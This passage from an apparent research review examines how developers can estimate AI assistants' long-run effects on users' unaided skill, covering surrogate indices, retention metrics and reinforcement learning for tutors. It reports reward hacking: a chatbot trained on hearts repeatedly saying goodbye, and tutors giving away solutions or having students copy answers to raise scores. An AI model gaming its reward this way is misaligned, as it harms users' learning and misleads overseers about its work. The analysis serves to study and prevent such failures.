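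Something similar could happen with an assistant. Suppose 80% of users are experienced and score 0.10 higher at the end of a conversation. They had already mastered the task, so their competence a year later doesn't change. The other 20% are beginners who score 0.20 lower and are 0.20 less competent a year later. The average score rises by 0.04, but average competence falls by 0.04. This problem disappears if the developer knows who the beginners are and lets the weights differ between the groups.

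### What online platforms have learned

Companies that run websites and apps have far more experience with this kind of prediction than AI developers do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The platforms typically need to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users in six months, based on a week of clicks, likes and return visits. The paper notes that chatbot companies may face a similar problem when they adjust a model.

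Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. When Netflix researchers analysed 200 experiments, the launch decision was the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of them. Microsoft reported that it could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction.

Reversals do happen, mainly with changes in content quality, aggressive ways of making money from games, and prices. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that usually push down clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three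 months it was higher than in a comparison group.

Participants also found that the short-run version of the outcome itself, such as this week's activity as a proxy for activity in six months, is often hard to beat. They mostly judged proxies by whether they led to the right decision, which is easier than getting the size of an effect right. In Riverside, the short-run employment effect had the right sign but was almost twice as large as the long-run effect. Short-run outcomes can also lead to poor decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that rules for targeting customers based on one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on existing practice, while a surrogate index matched the measured effect on 18-month revenue after the first month.

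The workshop agreed that past experiments are a better source for the weights than records of ordinary users. People with more free time use a service more this week and are more likely to be using it next year, even if this week's use has no effect on next year's. A 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, a music service, showed that estimates from ordinary records were often biased despite detailed controls, and some had the wrong sign.

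These are the views of people who run such experiments, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Long experiments are expensive, and teams usually stop the ones with very large effects early, so reversals may be more common than the completed experiments suggest.

### Why competence is a harder case

The short-run proxy for unaided competence is an early unaided test, which AI companies rarely have. They do measure assisted performance, but it can move in the opposite direction, as it did for the Turkish pupils who practised with the plain tutor. In earlier classes, pupils who practised well presumably did well in exams too, so an index based on those classes would have given practice scores a positive weight and predicted a large gain from the plain tutor.

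Even an unaided test can show the opposite of the long-run effect if it is given too early. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke asked students to read a short text and then either read it again or try to recall it. Those who read it twice remembered more after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%). For the same reason, an assistant that makes users work things out for themselves could look worse on a test at the end of the conversation but better on one a week later.

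The platforms' experience is also less reassuring because the long-run outcome they measured was activity. Facebook's users eventually became less active, so the company could see the damage in its own figures. An assistant's activity figures might improve when users lose a skill, because those users have more reason to come back.

### An assistant that never stops acting

A surrogate index works best for a treatment that ends before the developer measures the proxies, such as a job programme that lasts some months. A new assistant, however, stays in use and keeps affecting its users after the developer has finished measuring. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Hands Make Light Work* that this kind of continued exposure can violate surrogacy.

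A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Each week, the new assistant lowers a user's unaided score by 0.02 standard deviations relative to the old one, while ordinary work closes a tenth of any existing gap. The gap is 0.07 after four weeks and 0.20 after a year. But someone who fell behind by 0.07 for another reason and kept the old assistant would have made up almost all of it within the year. An index that correctly describes earlier users will therefore estimate an effect of about zero, which is the effect of using the new assistant for four weeks and then returning to the old one, rather than using it all year.

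A developer can instead measure users every week, estimate how each week's state leads to the next under each assistant, and project the process forward. With the numbers above, that would give the right answer. Sigerson and colleagues mention methods of this type. These methods assume that next week's state depends only on this week's state and the treatment, and that this relationship is the same every week.

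The state then has to include everything that affects the long-run outcome. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, two learners with equal skill can end up at opposite extremes because one delegates slightly more. A developer who measured only skill could not tell them apart.

### Retention as a misleading target

Until now the outcome has been unaided competence, but most companies that predict long-run effects use retention as the outcome, meaning whether people keep using the product. Retention is easy to record, matters to the business, and is some evidence of value, since people tend to abandon tools that don't help them.

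But people also come back because they can no longer manage alone, or because, like the worker with the spreadsheet formula, they never learned to. Even an index that predicted retention perfectly would therefore give a higher score to the assistant that taught her nothing.

The choice of target can reverse the sign of a proxy's weight. In the invented index for competence, requests for finished answers had a weight of −0.25. If people who ask for finished answers return more often, the same proxy has a positive weight in an index for retention. A developer who used the retention index could do all the statistics correctly and still train the assistant to encourage behaviour that lowers users' competence.

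Retention is still worth recording alongside an unaided test, because a teaching assistant can't help users who have left for a rival that just gives them answers. If retention rises while unaided scores stay level or improve, people are probably returning with new problems. Rising retention with falling scores is a reason to check for dependence, though some of those users may have reasonably decided that they no longer need the skill.

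### Candidate proxies for an assistant

| Proxy | What it could add to an index | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a new question, answered alone at the end of a conversation | An early version of the outcome itself | Favours easy practice; the assistant can coach users for it |
| Score on a new question, answered alone a week later | Also captures forgetting | Some users won't answer, and others will use a rival assistant |
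| Share of requests for finished answers | A sign of how much of the thinking users hand over | Experts in a hurry ask for finished answers too |
| Repeated requests for the same kind of task | A sign that the user isn't learning it | She may not want to |
| Time spent on a task before asking for help | A sign of practice | A chat window doesn't record it |
| Share of similar tasks done without the assistant | Measures reliance, the other half of the user state | Users have to report it |
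| Thumbs-up ratings and similar reactions | Plentiful and quick | Can reward flattery |
| Return visits | Reveal whether users give up on the product | Also rise with dependence |

Unaided scores have the strongest case as proxies, because they measure the outcome directly at an earlier date. At Middlebury, most of the gain from access to AI remained a week later, so the immediate result predicted the later one fairly well. The evidence on forgetting suggests keeping both the immediate and later scores where possible, since the difference between them indicates how long a lesson lasts.

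Some evidence supports including requests for finished answers as a proxy. The Middlebury students who had ChatGPT do the work lost their advantage in essay writing within a week, and in the logic-puzzle experiment, thinking before asking for help weakly predicted improvement. But participants chose these habits themselves, so the habits may partly reflect ability or interest. Any index weight a developer estimates from ordinary users has the same problem.

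The workshop preferred short, simple indices because managers lose confidence in a number when nobody can explain why it changed. A developer might therefore start with the two unaided scores and one measure of reliance, and add other measures only if they improve predictions of a measured long-run outcome.

### Correcting the weights for hidden differences between users

The weight of 0.40 on the end-of-conversation score came from comparing earlier users with one another. Motivated people probably do better on that question and also practise more during the year. If so, part of the weight reflects their motivation, which a new assistant may not change.

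Bibaut and colleagues use past experiments to remove this influence. Random assignment makes the groups in each experiment equally motivated on average, so motivation doesn't explain why one group scores higher at both four weeks and one year. Suppose three past experiments changed the end-of-conversation score by 0.10, 0.20 and −0.10 without affecting requests for finished answers, and changed competence after a year by 0.02, 0.04 and −0.02. The score's weight should then be 0.20 instead of 0.40, and the predicted effect of the new assistant becomes −0.07 instead of −0.09.

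Real experiments are noisier than this. By chance, one group may contain more motivated people than the other, which raises both its early and later scores. When the true effects are small, these chance differences dominate the comparison across experiments and bring back the original bias. The remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the outcome in the other, because chance differences in one half don't carry over to the other.

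Sigerson and colleagues say this approach needs at least as many long experiments as there are proxies in the index, and preferably many more. For an assistant, each experiment would have to end by testing users without its help, and hardly any published experiments do.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) offers a method that uses two extra measurements related to the hidden difference instead of an archive of experiments. One could be a test that users took before they had the assistant, since it reflects their ability and the assistant could not have affected it. The other could be a later survey of how much they want to learn, as long as the answers add no information about later competence beyond the proxies and the hidden motivation. On data from Job Corps, a US training programme, the method closely matched experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was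 biased.

Hung and Chen still assume that the treatment affects long-run outcomes only through the proxies, so their method would not help with an assistant that keeps acting. Bibaut and colleagues partly relax that assumption. They use some short-run measures as the paths through which a treatment works and others as signs of effects that bypass those paths. This works only if the second group captures the bypassing effects well enough.

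### Noisy proxies

One question at the end of a conversation is a poor measure of anyone's skill. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, show that noise of this kind makes the predicted effect too small. In their simplest case, $k$ proxies all measure the same hidden skill with independent errors, and the share of the true effect that the index recovers is

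$$\frac{k\,\sigma_S^2}{k\,\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Here $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance in skill between users and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the error in each proxy. If $\sigma_E^2$ is three times $\sigma_S^2$, one proxy recovers a quarter of the effect, so a true loss of 0.20 would look like 0.05, which a developer might dismiss. Nine such proxies recover three-quarters of the effect, and 27 recover 90%.

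When many proxies overlap, ordinary regression gives unstable weights. Lal and colleagues recommend ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. In their simulations, this and similar methods did much better than picking the few proxies most correlated with the outcome.

Averaging measurements works only if their errors are independent. Ten ratings of a user's skill by the same language model, based on the same messages, may repeat one mistake ten times. Asking the user a few short questions on different days would probably measure the skill better.

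### Learning from the results of whole experiments

Another method, from Hartog and colleagues, treats each past experiment, rather than each user, as one data point. To predict a new experiment's average effect on a later day, they select the past experiments whose early effects were most similar to its own, then use the average effect on each early day as a predictor. They tested this on 196 experiments at DoorDash, a US delivery company, using data from the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55.

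If the past experiments also left their changes running, their results already include the effect of continued exposure, so the method doesn't need the surrogacy assumption. It also requires only averages, so an AI developer could calculate each experiment's daily results and then delete the individual test scores. This would reduce the privacy risk of recording what people can't do alone.

But 55 days is a short time to lose or learn a skill, and the prediction depends on how relevant the archived experiments are. If they all changed an assistant's tone or speed, none is a good match for an experiment in which the assistant starts asking users to try a problem themselves first.

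### What happens when the index becomes the reward

So far the index has only helped a developer choose between finished assistants. If the developer trains on it, the assistant will develop whatever behaviour raises the proxies, including behaviour absent from the earlier records.

The invented index offers some easy opportunities. The assistant might go through a near copy of the final question just before asking it, raising the score by 0.30. It might also give finished answers before anyone asks, so that the share of requests for them falls by 0.40. The predicted gain in competence is

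$$0.40 \times 0.30 + (-0.25) \times (-0.40) = 0.22$$

The user has learned nothing and may even be doing less for herself than before. The index's weight on the share came from earlier users, and among them the share fell when people wanted to do more of the work.

One participant in the workshop described the same mistake on an ordinary platform, where activity after seven days had predicted activity after 60 days. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it raises seven-day activity but has no reason to expect 60-day activity to change.

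Meta has tried this with a real chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart, as users do for about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the same difference went with 5% higher odds.

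Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues then added the prediction to the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and compared the results in live use.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
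| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with a farewell were twice as likely as others to get one. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which would matter in a tutor.

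The model of users' reactions correctly predicted that the chatbot would receive more hearts, but the connection between hearts and a useful conversation weakened. The ten earlier versions could not have tested that connection under this pressure because none of them was trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues report that the trained versions had no effect on retention, and they did not measure dependence or unaided skill.

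The lower weight limited the damage, though farewells still nearly tripled. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two together. For competence, a developer could set a similar minimum on the accuracy and completeness of answers. Proxies that are hard to raise except by teaching also help, such as a question asked a week later that neither the user nor the assistant has seen before. A proxy left out of the reward can serve as a check. If the rewarded scores rise for months and the unrewarded one doesn't, the assistant is probably exploiting the index.

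### Rechecking the index

The workshop agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments, but that even a few are very useful. The developer can compare the predicted effect with the measured one in a holdout group. In the invented example, the index predicted an effect of −0.09, and the true effect was +0.03. A trial with about 1,100 people tested in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a discrepancy that large, if the prediction contained no error.

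The developer can run a first check before the year is up by using intermediate outcomes, as Athey and colleagues recommend. An index built from the first two weeks should predict unaided scores at three months, and among users with the same proxies, those scores should not depend on which assistant they had. If they do, the index misses part of the assistant's effect. Even if the index passes this test, its one-year prediction could be wrong, particularly if users' reliance is still changing.

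Tests of an index also go out of date. According to Sigerson and colleagues, an index works well only for experiments like those used to build it, and becomes outdated as the experiments change. Training on an index deliberately changes the assistant, so the developer needs a new holdout group after each substantial round of training, and should re-estimate the weights from the unaided scores of users who had the trained assistant. Those users must include people who stopped using it, because a short experiment mostly contains the most active users, who may respond differently from everyone else.

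## Rewards that look past the end of one conversation

For some skills, a developer can check part of what a surrogate index predicts by giving the user a problem to solve alone right after the conversation and rewarding the assistant based on how well the user does. The reward then accounts for the user's state at the end of the conversation, much as Bellman's equation includes the value of the next state.

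Reinforcement learning needs thousands of scored conversations, and it would be hard to find that many people willing to take a test after each one. So researchers have mostly trained tutors on simulated students.

### Predicting the student's next answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, rewarded a tutor for what the student would probably do one turn later. They used MathDial, a dataset of school math conversations in which crowd workers tutored GPT-3.5, which played a student with a wrong solution.

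For each tutor turn, they gathered four candidate messages, one from the human tutor, one from GPT-4o and two from smaller models. A separate model estimated the probability $y$ that the student's next answer would be correct. GPT-4o also marked each message for qualities such as accuracy, useful hints and holding back the final answer. With that mark rescaled to a number $r$ between 0 and 1, the score was

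$$\lambda y + (1-\lambda)\, r$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight, usually 0.5. When two candidates' scores differed by more than 0.1, the pair became a training example. Scarlatos and colleagues first taught a small Llama model to imitate GPT-4o's messages, then trained it on the pairs to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

The predicted chance of a correct next answer was 65% with the trained tutor, 49% with GPT-4o and 45% with the human tutors. GPT-4o rated the trained tutor's messages almost as highly as its own (9.37 and 9.40 out of 10). Two student volunteers compared messages at 50 points in the conversations and also preferred the trained tutor on average, but they hardly agreed on which message would lead to a correct answer (0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement).

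A tutor can raise this reward by asking easier questions. In one example, a student had miscalculated the profit on strawberries bought at \$50 a dozen. The human tutor told the student to try again, which gave a predicted success rate of 33%. The trained tutor asked for \$50 divided by 2, which gave 84%. Breaking a problem into manageable steps is often good teaching, but a question the student could already answer scores as well as one that teaches something. The prediction also covers only the next turn, so the reward doesn't measure whether the student can solve another problem later.

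### Testing the student on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, waited until the conversation was over. Their student was Llama 3.1 8B, and they chose mathematics problems that it solved between 1% and 60% of the time by itself. For each problem, the tutor, a model with 7 billion parameters, held eight separate conversations with the student. After each one, the student tried the problem several times with the whole conversation still in view, and the share of correct attempts became the solve rate $r_{\text{sol}}$. Language-model judges then rejected conversations in which the tutor had given away the answer or been unhelpful. The reward was

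$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda \cdot [\text{a judge rejects the conversation}]$$

where the square brackets equal 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and $\lambda$ is now the size of the penalty. The training algorithm compared the eight conversations and made the tutor's messages in the better ones more likely.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
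|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, $\lambda$ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, $\lambda$ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, $\lambda$ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, $\lambda$ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, $\lambda$ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer, because a student who can still read the solution nearly always gets the problem right. Larger penalties mostly reduced this and somewhat lowered the solve rate, though the figures do not change smoothly.

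The penalty is hard to set. Suppose, for example, that a student solves a problem 90% of the time after the tutor gives the solution and 60% of the time after good hints. Any penalty above 0.3 makes hints the better choice. On a harder problem, where the student still succeeds 90% of the time after seeing the solution but only 10% of the time after hints, the penalty has to exceed 0.8. A single value of $\lambda$ is therefore too weak for some problems or needlessly strict for others.

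The solve rate is also a weak measure of learning, because the student may have just read the solution to the problem it is solving. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on new problems would be a proper measure, and they did not test their tutor on real students.

### Hiding the tutor's words

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test so that giving the answer would no longer help. They built 8,671 pairs of problems that need the same method but have different answers. For example, the tutor might help with the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the test would ask for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. The student was again Llama 3.1 8B. Training worked as follows:

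1. Before any tutoring, the student tries the test problem 16 times. The share it gets right is $p_{\text{pre}}$.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the other problem, for at most eleven tutor messages.
3. The training program replaces every tutor message with the word "hidden" and leaves the student's own messages in place.
4. With only this record to look at, the student tries the test problem another 16 times. The share it gets right is $p_{\text{post}}$.
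5. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

6. A language-model judge checks whether the tutor made a factual mistake and whether it gave away the solution. If either happened, the reward is −0.2, whatever the gain.
7. The algorithm compares 16 conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor's messages in the better ones more likely.

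A tutor earns a reward of 0.33 when a student goes from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 8. If the student gets worse, the reward is the plain difference between the two shares of correct attempts. Long-winded tutors also lose part of any reward for improvement.

The two checks in step 6 are the binary reward gates. The earlier penalty was subtracted from the reward, but these gates replace it, so a large gain cannot make up for giving away the solution. A tutor fails for giving away the solution if it names the key method before the student has attempted anything, even in a question.

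### Why the tutor still gave away solutions

Macina and colleagues tested what each part of the method did by removing one part at a time when training a 4-billion-parameter tutor.

| Version of the method | Student's gain | Conversations that gave away the solution | Teaching quality, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 |
| Test on the tutored problem itself | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 |
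| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 3.18 |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, even though the student could not see the tutor's words during the test and had to solve a new problem. The student gained only 0.02 less than with the complete method, a difference well within chance. Reinforcement learning only discourages behaviour that scores worse than the alternatives, and giving away the solution scored about the same as teaching. With the gates, giving away the solution scored −0.2 instead of a typical gain of about 0.25.

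The student gained as much from copying steps as from finding them because the test hid only the tutor's words. If the tutor explained how to find the prime factors and the student repeated the steps, the repetition stayed in the record, and the student could follow it as a worked example during the test. Macina and colleagues noticed tutors exploiting this during development by stating an answer and asking the student to repeat it. Their final rules for the judge forbid this.

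The test therefore resembles an exam in which students may bring their own notes. People often struggle to use notes they copied without thinking, and without notes they must rely on memory. A simulated student of this kind reads its notes perfectly and has no other memory of the lesson, so it ends up in much the same state whether it worked something out or copied it. For the Turkish pupils who practised with a plain chatbot, the difference between working out answers and copying them was large enough to lower their exam results.

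The test was also insensitive to the quality of tutoring. Two other tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for the competent tutors. Much of the gain seems to have come from the student's own attempts at the problem, which it would have written with almost any tutor.

The gates reduced the problem but did not solve it. The small tutor still gave away the solution in 31% of conversations, and the largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, did so in 9% both before and after training. Macina and colleagues attribute the reduction to the gates, but their figures suggest that the new test problem also helped, because testing on the tutored problem instead raised the rate from 31% to 47% with the gates in place. The 13% in the last row is unreliable because that tutor often ran out of space while reasoning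 and sent the student an empty message. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once and only at the smallest size, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### The moves that training added and removed

Macina and colleagues also ran their largest tutor in new conversations with a different simulated student and sorted its messages into thirteen types, such as explaining or asking a guiding question. After training, explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of messages and supplied answers from 15.5% to 2.2%, as expected from the gates. Requests that the student justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. The reward has no term for justification, but a student that explains its reasoning writes down something it can use in the test.

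The tutor also stopped setting independent work. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help, and the benefit appears over several problems. Each training conversation covered only one problem, so asking the student to work alone used up a turn and earned no later reward. The reward was meant to measure what the student could do without the tutor, but training on it eliminated the practice that most directly prepares students for that. A better test at the end of the same conversation would probably not bring independent work back.

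In these conversations, the trained tutor scored higher than much larger commercial models at supporting students without helping too much. But when Macina and colleagues described the scoring criteria in the prompt, the commercial models did better than the trained tutor at avoiding too much help. The score of the model it was trained from also rose from 0.52 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.76 for the trained tutor, which had not seen the criteria. A developer should therefore test how well a careful prompt works before training a model. One Gemini model assigned all these scores and another played the student, and two models from the same company may share blind spots.

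### Judging advice after seeing its consequences

A post-test works when the outcome is a testable skill. For other kinds of help, such as advice on a purchase, the outcome depends on what the user does next. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the consequences of the user's actions before asking for a rating.

They distinguish two ways to value a conversation. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when it ends, $w$ the actual state of the world, and $U(w,z)$ how well things then turn out for her, given how she acts. The foresight value is what she expects at that moment:

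$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(w,z)\right]$$

Here $b$ stands for her beliefs about the world, which the assistant has just influenced. The hindsight value replaces her beliefs with those of a separate model, $P$, which has not seen the conversation:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\left[U(w,z)\right]$$

Suppose an assistant tells a shopper that a television has the 8K resolution she needs, and she is 95% sure the claim is true. If the purchase is worth 1 to her when the claim is true and −1 when it is false, its foresight value is 0.90. If the television is not 8K, its hindsight value is −1. An assistant trained on ratings at the end of the conversation learns to raise the foresight value, which false claims can easily do.

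In the main experiment, the assistant knew the features and prices of three products, and a simulated shopper with one requirement asked about them. Training had five steps:

1. The assistant produces two versions of its advice.
2. For each version, a larger model playing the shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The same larger model reveals whether the purchase met the requirement.
4. Knowing this, the simulated shopper chooses the version that served it better.
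5. The assistant trains on about 10,000 such choices.

Liang and colleagues also trained an assistant on choices made without step 3. The simulated shoppers rated it 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the value of their purchases averaged −0.71. For the assistant trained with hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the value 0.18. When the assistant's own weaker model simulated the outcomes, the value was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do limited damage because they do not depend on what the assistant says, so it gains nothing by trying to cause them.

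They then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the assistants, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and could keep or return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
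| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' ratings at the end of the conversation were almost the same. The study is good evidence, from real people, that scoring consequences can improve outcomes that a one-conversation rating misses. But the participants were shopping for an invented requirement, risked none of their own money, and learned the outcome within minutes.

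The method is harder to apply to skills. Nothing the assistant says changes whether a television has 8K resolution, so the simulation can leave out the conversation. But whether an office worker can write a formula next month depends largely on how the assistant helped her, so the simulation would have to include the conversation and an accurate model of how people learn. The assistant could then exploit any errors in that model, for example by giving long explanations that the simulation wrongly treats as effective.

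Skills also take longer to show their value. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from looking only $N$ steps ahead is at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$ when the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. If each step is a week and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the estimated difference between two assistants after a simulated year could still be off by up to 59 points out of a possible 100. That is the worst case, but it means a short simulation guarantees little about a skill that lasts for years.

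### Leaving the user the decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried to avoid predicting what the user wants. Researchers use "empowerment" for the influence that someone's actions have on what happens later. Ellis and colleagues applied it to an assistant that suggests code while a person types. For the text so far, $x$, the next thing the person writes, $a$, and the future text, $f$, they define empowerment as

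$$I(a; f \mid x)$$

This quantity, the mutual information, measures how much knowing her next step reduces uncertainty about the rest of the program. If any programmer would write the same next line, we learn nothing from seeing it about what she will write later, so her empowerment at that point is close to zero. The assistant should write that line for her and stop where she has a real choice.

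Mutual information is hard to calculate for long texts, so the training method uses predictability instead:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random place.
2. Ask a language model how probable the actual continuation is, adding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that text and then stop.

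If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.40, their running products are 0.95, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the user. The assistant receives no reward after the conversation. The method relies on the argument that finishing predictable text lets the user reach the decisions that matter sooner.

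In simulations, a language model playing the programmer solved nearly three times as many difficult problems, on average, with Ellis and colleagues' assistant as with one trained to copy the next stretch of code. The researchers also ran a study with 18 people. Each spent 25 minutes on a programming problem alone, then 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants, in random order. The comparison assistant was the untrained model with its suggestions limited to 20 tokens. Of the participants, 78% preferred the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other one, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted from it.

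Unpredictable text isn't always important, however. A variable name may be hard to guess but make no difference to the program. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation gives only a rough upper limit on empowerment. They also trained the assistant on programs written by a language model, so it learned to leave a person the choices that were hard for a model to predict.

Empowerment in this sense counts what a person can bring about with the assistant present, so it need not mean unaided skill. For a beginner, the routine parts of a program may be what she needs to practise. The office worker's weekly formula is highly predictable, so an assistant trained this way would complete it for her every time, and she would be free to make decisions about her report without ever learning to write the formula.

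Ellis and colleagues did not test what participants could do after using the assistants. The 25 minutes participants spent alone came before they used the assistants, so that time gave them a chance to understand the problem but could not show whether the assistants affected their skill. A developer could instead define empowerment as the user's influence over outcomes once the assistant is gone. This would be much closer to unaided competence, but measuring it would again require a withdrawal test or a simulated person who learns realistically.

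### How simulated students differ from real ones

None of the three tutors described here was tested with real students in the paper that introduced it. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of evidence across the field. Of the 88 papers on conversational tutors they examined, 77 judged the quality of the teaching, but only ten measured whether people learned, and one tested learning on new material or after a delay. Many of these papers never claimed to show that people learned, so the low figure is not a failure rate, but it leaves developers with few results to check a simulation against.

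The simulated student in *The Assistance Dilemma* makes real mistakes, which is an advantage over a capable model that pretends to be confused. But its weights never change, so what it learns exists only as text in its record. Hiding the tutor's messages removes some of that text at once, whereas people forget gradually and remember better what they have worked to understand. A realistic model of forgetting would have to depend on that effort, which the copied solutions bypass.

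The simulation also leaves out differences in motivation. The simulated student is told that it will face a test and should cooperate with the teacher, because the teacher knows more. Real learners may be bored, or may only want an answer to hand in as homework. In the chess experiment, even people who wanted to improve asked for more and more help. A tutor that keeps asking for justifications might teach a cooperative simulated student very well but drive real users to a different assistant. The simulated student cannot leave, so the training reward does not penalize the tutor for driving users away.

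Adak and colleagues report that teachers who reviewed simulated students found them unrealistically attentive, and that simulated students differed from real learners in the mistakes they made and how they learned. They recommend checking whether a simulated student responds to different kinds of teaching as people do, because it can sound convincing without doing so. A developer could start with experiments whose results in people are already known. If simulated students learn about as much from a tutor that gives answers as from one that gives hints, as they did without the gates, they fail to reproduce the large difference seen in the Turkish experiment. Training a tutor with them would then do little to favor hints.

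Some evidence from real learners is encouraging, though it concerns other tutors. Adak and colleagues cite several controlled studies in which structured tutoring by language models improved learning, and one in which reinforcement learning chose the order of practice problems over five months and raised high-school students' unaided exam scores. They also describe a tutor that made people more engaged but taught them no more than reading did.

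Replacing the simulated students with people during training would be very difficult. A typical run in *The Assistance Dilemma* uses about 25,600 conversations, each followed by 16 attempts at the same test problem. A person can take that test only once without remembering it, so the reward would be a single noisy answer. Testing the finished tutor on people is much cheaper, since a trial with a few hundred people in each group could detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between it and the same model with a careful prompt. If the trained tutor is no better, the developer has lost the money spent on one training run but has learned something about the simulator.

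## Training across many conversations with the same user

Macina and colleagues' tutor stopped setting independent work because its reward covered only one problem. A multi-session objective can reward such work because it covers a series of conversations with the same user. The assistant trains on the long-run return $J$ or on an outcome at the end of the series, such as an exam score. The assistant also needs a running estimate of the user state, because a beginner and an expert need different help.

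Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, went part of the way with real students.

### A Python course in ten Taipei high schools

In the first half of 2025, students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python course of ten modules. They watched recorded lectures and solved practice problems on a website with a GPT-4o chatbot that was instructed not to give direct answers. Students could submit solutions as often as they liked but had to solve each problem before moving on, and the site disabled copying and pasting.

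Chung and colleagues randomly assigned students either to a fixed sequence of practice problems, which went from easy to hard within each module, or to a sequence in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose each problem's difficulty from four levels. Both groups had the same lectures and chatbot, so the algorithm decided only what a student practised next and did not write the chatbot's replies.

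### Estimating what a student knows

Chung and colleagues inferred how well each student understood loops from how many attempts the student needed to solve each problem. Because students often resubmit code after correcting a typing mistake, a language model read the successive versions and counted only attempts that changed the program's logic. This count was a better signal than the raw number of submissions, but still a weak one. It explained 14% of the differences in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8% for raw submissions.

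The algorithm describes each student in each module with three hidden numbers. After a lot of practice, she would still need $c_2$ attempts on a standard problem. At the start she needs $c_1$ more than that, and $\tau$ is the speed at which she learns. If $E_t$ is the number of attempts she can be expected to need after $t$ problems, then $E_0 = c_1 + c_2$, and a problem of difficulty $a$, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard, changes it to

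$$E_{t+1} = c_2 + (E_t - c_2)\,e^{-\tau(1.2 + a)}$$

Each problem therefore closes a fraction of the gap between her current performance and her best performance. For a slow learner ($\tau = 0.2$), an easy problem closes 21% of the gap and a very hard one closes 57%.

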